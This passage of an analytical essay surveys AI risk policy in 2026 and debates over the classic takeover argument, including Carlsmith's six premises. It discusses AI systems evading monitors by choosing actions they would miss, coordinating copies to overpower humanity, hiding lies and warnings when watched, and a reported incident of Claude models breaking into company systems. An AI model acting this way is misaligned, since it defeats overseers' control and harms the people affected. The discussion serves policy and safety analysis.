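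Senate Bill 53 has changed what companies must publish. It is harder to show that the law changed how they build or test models, since OpenAI and others had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Under the law, companies design their own precautions and officials can check what they claim. Singer and colleagues defend it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. On that view, the Hugging Face case exposed a gap that legislators can now close, though this would take another round of lawmaking.

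### New York's law and its fines

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They will also have to send officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. National Law Review says these summaries are due every quarter. The summary requirement addresses a weakness in the European rules, because it applies before a model escapes or goes on sale.

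New York's fines are small. A first violation can cost a company $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. The same company's maximum fine in Europe would be $1.5 billion, 500 times as much. New York's fine alone gives the company almost no reason to obey a rule that would delay a profitable model by a month, though publicity and the threat of further action might give it one.

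The law isn't in force yet, so nobody knows whether it will change conduct. The state has opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November.

### Subpoenas, lawsuits and an election

Federal officials can save time by using powers they already have. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Its inquiry began that summer and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs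 testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

Those changes are still only a possibility. The commission's powers also suit some harms better than others. It could more easily show that a company misled customers about a product's safety than that an unreleased model threatens people who never bought anything.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and attorneys general from eight more states followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for different ages.

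Those protections are a change in OpenAI's conduct, though the company may have had several reasons for making it, and no court has yet ruled on the states' claims. Liability is well suited to these harms because the victims are identifiable and a company that loses in court can compensate them. If the lawsuits succeed, they will show that the feedback works for harms to individual users. They would be much weaker evidence about a catastrophe, because no lawsuit could repair the damage.

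Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI as an issue seemed to decide few contests outside local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

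So far this is a change in attention. The new Congress doesn't sit until January, and a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", Jefferson Public Radio reports.

### Two kinds of rule in China

China's government is working on AI safety as well as trade. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Both weaken any American argument that China will never take the risk seriously. But neither is a rule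 yet, and neither has visibly changed what Chinese developers do.

The trade measures are further along. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, exempting those already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This rule constrains developers and might slow the spread of some abilities, but it doesn't require anyone to make a model safer.

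### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should focus less on stopping dangerous AI from existing and more on limiting the damage it can do. They call this resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience against cyberattacks means using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids, and paying experts to report flaws. Resilience against engineered diseases means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI.

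Critics of superintelligence theory object to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities in few hands. Governments could do this with nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep AI capabilities scarce, governments would have to license developers, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps limit what researchers may publish.

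They also warn that such powers tend to grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress later passed a narrower version that covered people who knowingly help a crime.

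Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay that nonproliferation policies such as licensing concentrate power and create single points of failure. If only three companies may build advanced AI, those companies and the officials who license them gain great influence, and a theft or serious mistake at one of them has far greater consequences. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could also suddenly make licensing ineffective, and a society that had relied on it would have few other defences.

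Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some restrictions. They think testing before release could give defenders useful time, and they call controls on chip exports a modest intervention. They also admit that resilience needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, that the US federal government is bad at this kind of coordination, and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. Poor coordination is a serious weakness in a policy meant to replace stricter controls.

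Resilience also works better against people who misuse AI than against an AI that pursues its own goals. Most of the examples offered for it involve misuse, and society can recover from most attacks of that sort. The classic argument is about an AI with its own goals that needs to win only once. The AI Futures Project compares the two dangers to ordinary computer security and espionage. Strong passwords keep out common criminals, but an intelligence service facing a rival state must also make sure its own staff are loyal. On that comparison, resilience is useful early on but fails against a hostile superintelligence.

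### A halt

Yudkowsky and Soares think the response must be complete before superintelligence exists, because there would be no time to correct anything afterwards. They expect the right-hand side of the inequality above to be close to zero. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, therefore calls for an international halt, with monitors watching any large collection of AI chips. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved*, a page on the book's website, judged in August 2025 that no government had yet mounted a serious response. It warned that officials might never understand the problem and would treat AI as a normal technology.

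In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which takes a similar approach within one country. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, but Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that existing models have those traits. Congress has not passed the bill. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which would target the use of AI inside the companies that build it.

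Narayanan and Kapoor's point about bottlenecks is a weaker objection to a halt than to attempts to keep existing abilities scarce. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, but training a better one still takes huge numbers of specialised chips from very few manufacturers. Cottier and Bye were able to estimate the size of a Chinese data centre from satellite photographs, and inspectors with access to the sites could make better estimates. The United States and China would still have to agree to a halt, and maintain it as more efficient training methods let developers use fewer chips.

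The warning about concentrated power also applies differently to a halt than to licensing. Licensing gives a few developers a privilege, whereas a halt stops them all. But a halt would still give enormous authority to whoever inspected the data centres and decided when research could resume. And if AI does turn out to be a normal technology, a halt would deprive people of years of better medicine and cheaper services for little gain in safety.

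### Policies that both camps endorsed

Despite these differences, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group agreed on a good deal of policy in their 2025 joint statement in Asterisk. They all regard alignment as unsolved and want more research on it. Until that research succeeds, they say, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

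They also want governments to hire people who understand AI. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it. Several of their other proposals overlap with the new state laws.

| What both camps want | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety measures | California requires it; New York and Illinois will from January 2027 |
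| Independent auditors evaluate models regularly | Illinois will require safety compliance audits from 2027; California registers auditors but doesn't oblige companies to use them |
| Whistleblowers have legal protection | California protects them |
| The public learns quickly of any secret surge in AI capability | New York will require quarterly risk summaries on internal models, but companies send these to officials |

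The joint statement also recommends safe harbours, which would legally protect independent researchers who test AI systems. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor could still find no concrete federal action on safe harbours, transparency or audits. Americans have therefore had to rely on a few states for measures that the best-known optimists and pessimists both support.

The two camps disagree about what happens if AI comes to match the best people at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect audits, monitoring and limits on access to keep working alongside alignment. The *AI 2027* group expects those controls to fail as AI surpasses the people operating them, so everything would depend on having already solved alignment. The group accepts that people might one day hand important decisions to AI, once the systems have been rigorously shown to be safe, but says that nobody is close to being able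 to show this.

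## Which parts of the classic argument need a single, sudden AI

Defenders of the classic argument can accept most of what its critics say about copying, adoption, competition and law, and still expect people to lose control of AI. They reply that the power and aims AI ends up with matter more than how it arrives. If AI systems together become more powerful than humanity and don't share its aims, people are in danger whether there is one system or a million, and whether the change takes a week or thirty years.

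### The same end by another route

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if anyone builds superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, 2025). The book illustrates this with a story about a single AI named Sable, but *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the book's website, says it "doesn't really matter" whether one AI or a collection carries out the plan. Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on a sudden jump either. They argue that human society pulled ahead of chimpanzee society slowly at first and then quickly, and that what matters now is the size of the gap.

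This is broader than the position Yudkowsky defended against Hanson in 2008, when he argued for a local takeoff. He and Soares still guess that machine intelligence has thresholds, past which a small improvement brings a large gain in ability. But their argument doesn't depend on that guess, according to *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page on the site. The AI systems in their story cause a catastrophe without being very far beyond human level.

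*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* also considers a world in which many superhuman AI systems enforce property rights among themselves, as Hanson expects. It compares this world to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions by running across a board of options. Nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would collapse, but the humans in the city would surely end up with the power. AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting people's, much as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without his neighbours thinking him a thief.

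The comparison between people and mice works only if AI systems are already far more capable than people. For at least part of the transition, people could constrain AI systems by reading contracts, hiring lawyers or cutting off a city's electricity, none of which mice can do.

Holden Karnofsky, who once proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, now thinks many AI systems could defeat humanity even if each were only about as capable as a person. His argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. If training a model takes as much computing as running one copy for 300 million years, the same computers can run 300 million copies for one year. Using published estimates of these computing requirements, he calculates that whoever built the first human-level AI could immediately run several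 hundred million copies, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer.

Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power between companies or countries would help. He argues that if the AI systems all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with humanity's. But he asks readers to assume this coordination and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. His argument therefore shows that an attack by AI systems might succeed, not that one is likely. Large numbers also don't guarantee effective action. Some agents in Paliskara and colleagues' bigger teams sat idle, though developers have a strong incentive to fix that.

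### Why critics care about the route

Critics answer that the route helps determine the outcome, partly because it affects which AI systems exist. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world that ends up with one dominant AI, where safety depends on aligning that system during the final critical moments, with a fairly stable world of many AI systems that compete and cooperate. In the second world, the systems might copy themselves in growing numbers, so competition would influence which kinds became common, regardless of what their original developers intended.

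The route also affects what people know and who is in charge. A society that had used strong AI for thirty years would have seen many failures and built defences against them, some using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a long chain of events separates a new capability from its effect on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. A Lawfare review of the book makes a similar point by listing three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

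The defenders' reply is convincing as a conditional statement. Few critics would deny that people are in danger if AI systems are more powerful than humans and have different aims from theirs. But critics doubt that both conditions will be met, and the processes the classic argument left out could affect either one.

Yudkowsky and Soares still keep one sudden element. They argue that AI systems weak enough to study safely will unavoidably differ in critical ways from the first ones strong enough to be dangerous, even if progress between them is gradual. If so, researchers have to get something right the first time. This argument is most persuasive if a single system could win outright on its first serious attempt. If many systems of similar strength gain influence gradually, the first dangerous failure might do great harm but still leave people able to respond.

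### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) includes such an intermediate failure in its version of the argument. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. They don't have to be superintelligent, because they may be mediocre at everything else.

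He gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070. Each estimate assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the probability that all six premises are true.

| Premise | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
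| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all people permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith notes that people often think the argument requires a fast takeoff, a break with past trends, one dominant actor, an intelligence explosion or an AI that improves itself. He thinks any of these could make a difference, but he assumes none of them. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single person or institution rules it. Garfinkel's low probability for a very large jump therefore doesn't refute any of the argument's six premises.

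This version leaves out decisive strategic advantage and the singleton. It keeps instrumental convergence as the reason a system with the wrong goals would seek power. The treacherous turn becomes one of several reasons a dangerous system might seem attractive to use. Its developers might also overestimate their control over it, or know about the risk and accept it. Something like the orthogonality thesis supports the last premise, because people might lose little if every sufficiently intelligent system came to value what is good. Carlsmith doubts that this would happen, observing that a program designed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent.

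The fourth premise describes a stage that the classic argument mostly skips. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of COVID-19's cost to the United States. Damage on that scale would still leave people in charge, and Carlsmith thinks they might well recover. Afterward, he writes, governments could pass laws, companies could recall products, and countries might even agree to bans that had seemed impossible.

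He also explains why people might use systems they don't trust. Suppose scientists had bred extremely clever chimpanzees that could quickly design a vaccine but would seize power if they got the chance. During a pandemic, people would face enormous pressure to use them. Politicians and companies that refused the chimpanzees' help would lose to those that accepted it. None of this requires one chimpanzee to be far cleverer than the others.

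*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its evidence around claims closely related to Carlsmith's. It treats situational awareness (an AI knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use) as a separate precondition. The cybersecurity tests of 2026 suggest that models are gaining this awareness but that it is still unreliable.

### Which premises the omitted processes affect

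The processes that critics describe don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

| Omitted process | Premises it mainly affects | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover between developers | 4 and 5 | Raises 4, because careless developers get strong systems too; lowers 5, because no system is far ahead of the rest |
| Gradual progress and small failures | 3, 4 and 5 | Lowers all three, if people fix the causes and not just the visible faults |
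| Specialised services in place of agents | 2 | Lowers it |
| Slow diffusion | 4 and 5 | Lowers both, because fewer AI systems control anything important |
| Internal deployment | 1, 4 and 5 | Raises all three, because strong systems arrive sooner and outsiders see fewer of their failures |
| Competition between developers | 2 and 4 | Raises both, except where customers punish the fault |
| Many interacting systems | 5 | Lowers it if they restrain one another; raises it if they collude or fail together |
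| Laws, regulators and public pressure | 4 and 5 | Lowers both, if the response comes in time |

Carlsmith makes some of these connections himself. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because highly specialised systems might be able to do the work. He doubts the fourth premise partly because of early warnings, regulation and market pressure. The other connections are rougher, since most of these processes affect several premises a little.

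Only one row addresses the third premise, which is about how hard alignment is. The number of AI companies and how quickly hospitals adopt AI have little direct effect on that difficulty. Most of the critics' case therefore concerns the fourth and fifth premises, which make a large difference to the argument.

Because the total is a product, halving any one estimate halves the total. If the fifth estimate falls from 40% to 20%, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. A critic who halves both the fourth and the fifth gets 1.3%. A defender who thinks people would respond badly, and puts both at 90%, gets 16%. Their totals differ by a factor of 12, even though they agree about everything else, including how hard alignment is.

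But a critic should not count the same reassurance twice. The fifth estimate applies only after laws, customers and regulators have failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose half of possible futures have strong institutions, which let such damage happen 30% of the time, and half have weak ones, which always let it happen. The overall chance of such damage is then 65%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate for his fourth premise. But 77% of the futures with such damage have weak institutions. Somebody who trusts institutions should therefore lower the fourth estimate a good deal, and be less confident about what institutions would do after the damage.

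Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't limited to the six premises, so it doesn't show how much the original has changed since.

Events have also made the first two premises look much more likely than they did in 2021. AI companies now sell agents that make and carry out plans, and AI has surpassed most experts at some kinds of mathematics and at finding flaws in software. If both premises were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the total would be about 10%. But the other estimates might well change too. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise allowed for up to fifty years of work on alignment, and there may be far less time than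 that.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor object to all estimates like these. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they accept probabilities based on similar past events, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or on a precise model, as when a poker player calculates the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has neither, so they regard the estimates as personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

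Carlsmith's figures support this complaint. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

The number of premises can also distort the result. If someone never gives any claim more than 90%, an argument with six premises can't come out higher than 53%, while the same argument written with three could reach 73%. Carlsmith tested this by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about the same answer, 4.6%. He conceded that the check was weak because he already had the original six in mind. A catastrophe could also happen without all six being true, so the total is a lower bound even on the risk from AI that seeks power. It also leaves out misuse and most forms of gradual disempowerment.

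The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war has the same problem, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a risk whose probability people can reasonably estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. In another exercise, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war.

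Narayanan and Kapoor are right that 5% isn't a measurement, and nobody should use it like an accident rate. But they also have to rely on judgment when they describe a future in which people stay in control as the median outcome. That forecast has no reference class either, and it is less exact. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing positions than for finding the true risk. It shows, for instance, that two people arguing about whether AI will form a singleton may be arguing about something neither of their estimates depends on.

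### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's most direct answer to the end-point argument is that people can stay in charge of an AI even if it doesn't share their aims. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call AI a tool that people can and should control, and deny that this requires technical breakthroughs. The controls they describe fall between confining a superintelligence and having a person approve every action. Auditors would check a system before and during its use, monitors would alert someone when it behaved unexpectedly, and each system would have only the access its task required.

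They compare this to protecting people from phishing, where criminals use fake emails to steal passwords. An email program that refused to write suspicious messages would mostly annoy honest users. Filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

Control and alignment overlap in Carlsmith's third premise, which is about what a system would do in practice. That depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals. A system with bad goals still counts as aligned in this sense if limited access and good monitoring keep it from ever having a worthwhile chance to seek power. In his terms, Narayanan and Kapoor give the third premise a low probability, and they can do so without being optimistic about anyone's ability to choose an AI's goals.

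The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In its *AI 2027* scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group doubts that control will work on much stronger systems. If the systems doing the monitoring are also very capable AI, people may have to consider whether those systems are plotting against them, which isn't a concern with simple software like a spam filter.

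Strength matters because a strong enough AI could evade a monitor that works well in tests. Suppose a monitor catches 99 out of 100 harmful actions in tests. If an AI causes harm by accident, the monitor should catch about 99% of its harmful actions in use as well. But if the AI can work out which actions the monitor would miss, and takes only those, the monitor will catch none of them, however well it did in tests. Developers could add more monitors and restrict what the AI learns about them, which would help as long as the AI couldn't find the gaps.

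Control can also fail long before AI is strong enough to outwit anyone. In 2026, a configuration mistake let Claude models break into real companies' systems. Audits are good at finding this sort of fault, so the incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, but it also casts some doubt on their confidence that people will follow it.

For very strong systems, they argue instead that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea. They say intelligence isn't one quantity that can keep rising, and they don't think it brings unlimited power. The AI Futures Project answers with a half-joking 2017 paper that Garfinkel co-wrote, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*. It uses similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger than a human. This is a good answer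 to the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't show that an AI far beyond people in most respects could get past a locked door or a missing permission, which is what the dispute about control depends on.

Even people who expect control to fail eventually may want it for the time it gives them. Carlsmith wrote in November 2025 that the most promising plan he knew of was either to get lucky or to have AI systems below superintelligence solve alignment. Those systems might have many kinds of faults and might try to undermine the research, so somebody would have to control them while they worked. He didn't think that Anthropic, which he was about to join, or anyone else had an adequate plan.

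### Predicting from the range of possible designs

Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so both sides rely heavily on abstract reasoning. Bostrom and others argued that most possible goals would lead a powerful agent to harm people. Garfinkel distrusts this common form of reasoning. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, he gives the example of an aeroplane with 100 windows, which can be left open or closed in about 10^30 ways, yet engineers reliably deliver the only one with all of them shut.

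Garfinkel makes the same point about human preferences. Most possible preferences about how the atoms in a room are arranged would involve tearing up the furniture, yet hardly anybody wants that. The risk depends on whether the process that produces a machine, or a mind, tends to favour harmless versions.

The best response to Garfinkel is that this process can only correct what developers can detect. An engineer can see an open window, but a developer who trains an AI sees its behaviour, and Carlsmith says that with current methods nobody directly controls or understands the goals behind it. If a safe goal and a dangerous one lead to the same behaviour throughout training, then training does not directly favour the safe one. The range of possible goals then matters again, though only for goals that fit everything the developer has seen.

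Even so, counting those goals wouldn't give a probability, because a training method might produce some of them far more easily than others. Abstract reasoning is more useful here for guiding research. It suggests studying cases where good behaviour in training is compatible with different goals, and creating situations where those goals would lead an AI to act differently.

### New arguments for an old conclusion

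In 2020 Garfinkel was also uneasy that the arguments had changed while the conclusion stayed the same. He found the older arguments detailed but unconvincing. The newer ones seemed more plausible to him, but many appeared only in a few recent blog posts. He wouldn't have been comfortable asking people to spend millions of dollars or change careers on that basis alone, although he supported more work on AI safety.

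Carlsmith acknowledges that some people's arguments have drifted, but says the basic idea has stayed the same for him: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were wrong they might have reasons to take power from people. His report partly answered Garfinkel's complaint by setting out a modern version of the argument at length. Garfinkel gave Carlsmith comments on the report.

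A replacement argument is weaker evidence the more easily people could have found one if the conclusion were false. Suppose clever, worried people would come up with a plausible new argument 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Hearing one should then multiply the odds of danger by only 1.5, raising a 10% probability to about 14%. Carlsmith says most of the people he discusses AI with are far more worried about it than average, so the second figure could be quite high. He also has a general sense that visions of the future this specific usually turn out to be wrong.

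Dropping the assumption of a singleton seems to have strengthened the classic argument, because people could lose power to many systems as well as to one. The argument depended more on suddenness, which explained why nobody would learn to correct misaligned AI in time. Anyone who gives up that assumption has to find another explanation.

Carlsmith offers several reasons why a gradual takeoff could still end in catastrophe. Punishing an AI for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems may produce fewer warnings because they know when they would get caught. And some developers may carry on even after everyone understands the problem. All of these are plausible, and the tests of 2026 provide some support for the second. But the older version of the argument didn't need these claims, and they could be false. Someone who stops assuming a sudden takeoff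 should therefore be somewhat less confident that a catastrophe will happen, unless new evidence has made up the difference.

### Scepticism about speed and scale

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams distinguished claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go, a distinction that helps to place most of the critics. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) describes three common predictions that each combine both kinds of claim: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams sympathises with the sceptics, but thinks their best arguments count only against the speed and scale. He thinks none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the predictions might be right.

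Williams supports the claim about direction partly with forecasting records. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters chosen for their past success gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so. By November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams also says that a scenario for the years up to 2026, written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, has held up surprisingly well.

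Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same scenario. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say most of its predictions about society got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded. Progress in mathematics is strong evidence for Carlsmith's first premise but much weaker evidence for the fourth and fifth, which depend on what people and institutions do.

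Narayanan is one of the sceptics Williams names, though he doesn't fit the distinction perfectly. He and Kapoor argue mainly that change will be slow, but they also doubt that greater intelligence will give AI much more power over people. If they are right about that, AI may never reach the end point that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

For critics who dispute only the speed, the danger comes later but doesn't go away. Carlsmith notes that his risk estimates would be higher for a deadline later than 2070. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe, and compare planning for it to planning for electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project replies that people often regret leaving slow problems to a later generation, as with bacteria that now resist almost every antibiotic. Doctors in the 1950s already had antibiotics and knew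 that bacteria could become resistant, so they could have prescribed the drugs more carefully, but nobody in 1780 could have written useful rules for a power grid. AI is more like antibiotics in that researchers can already study misaligned behaviour in current models, but they can't yet test whether their remedies would work on a superintelligence.
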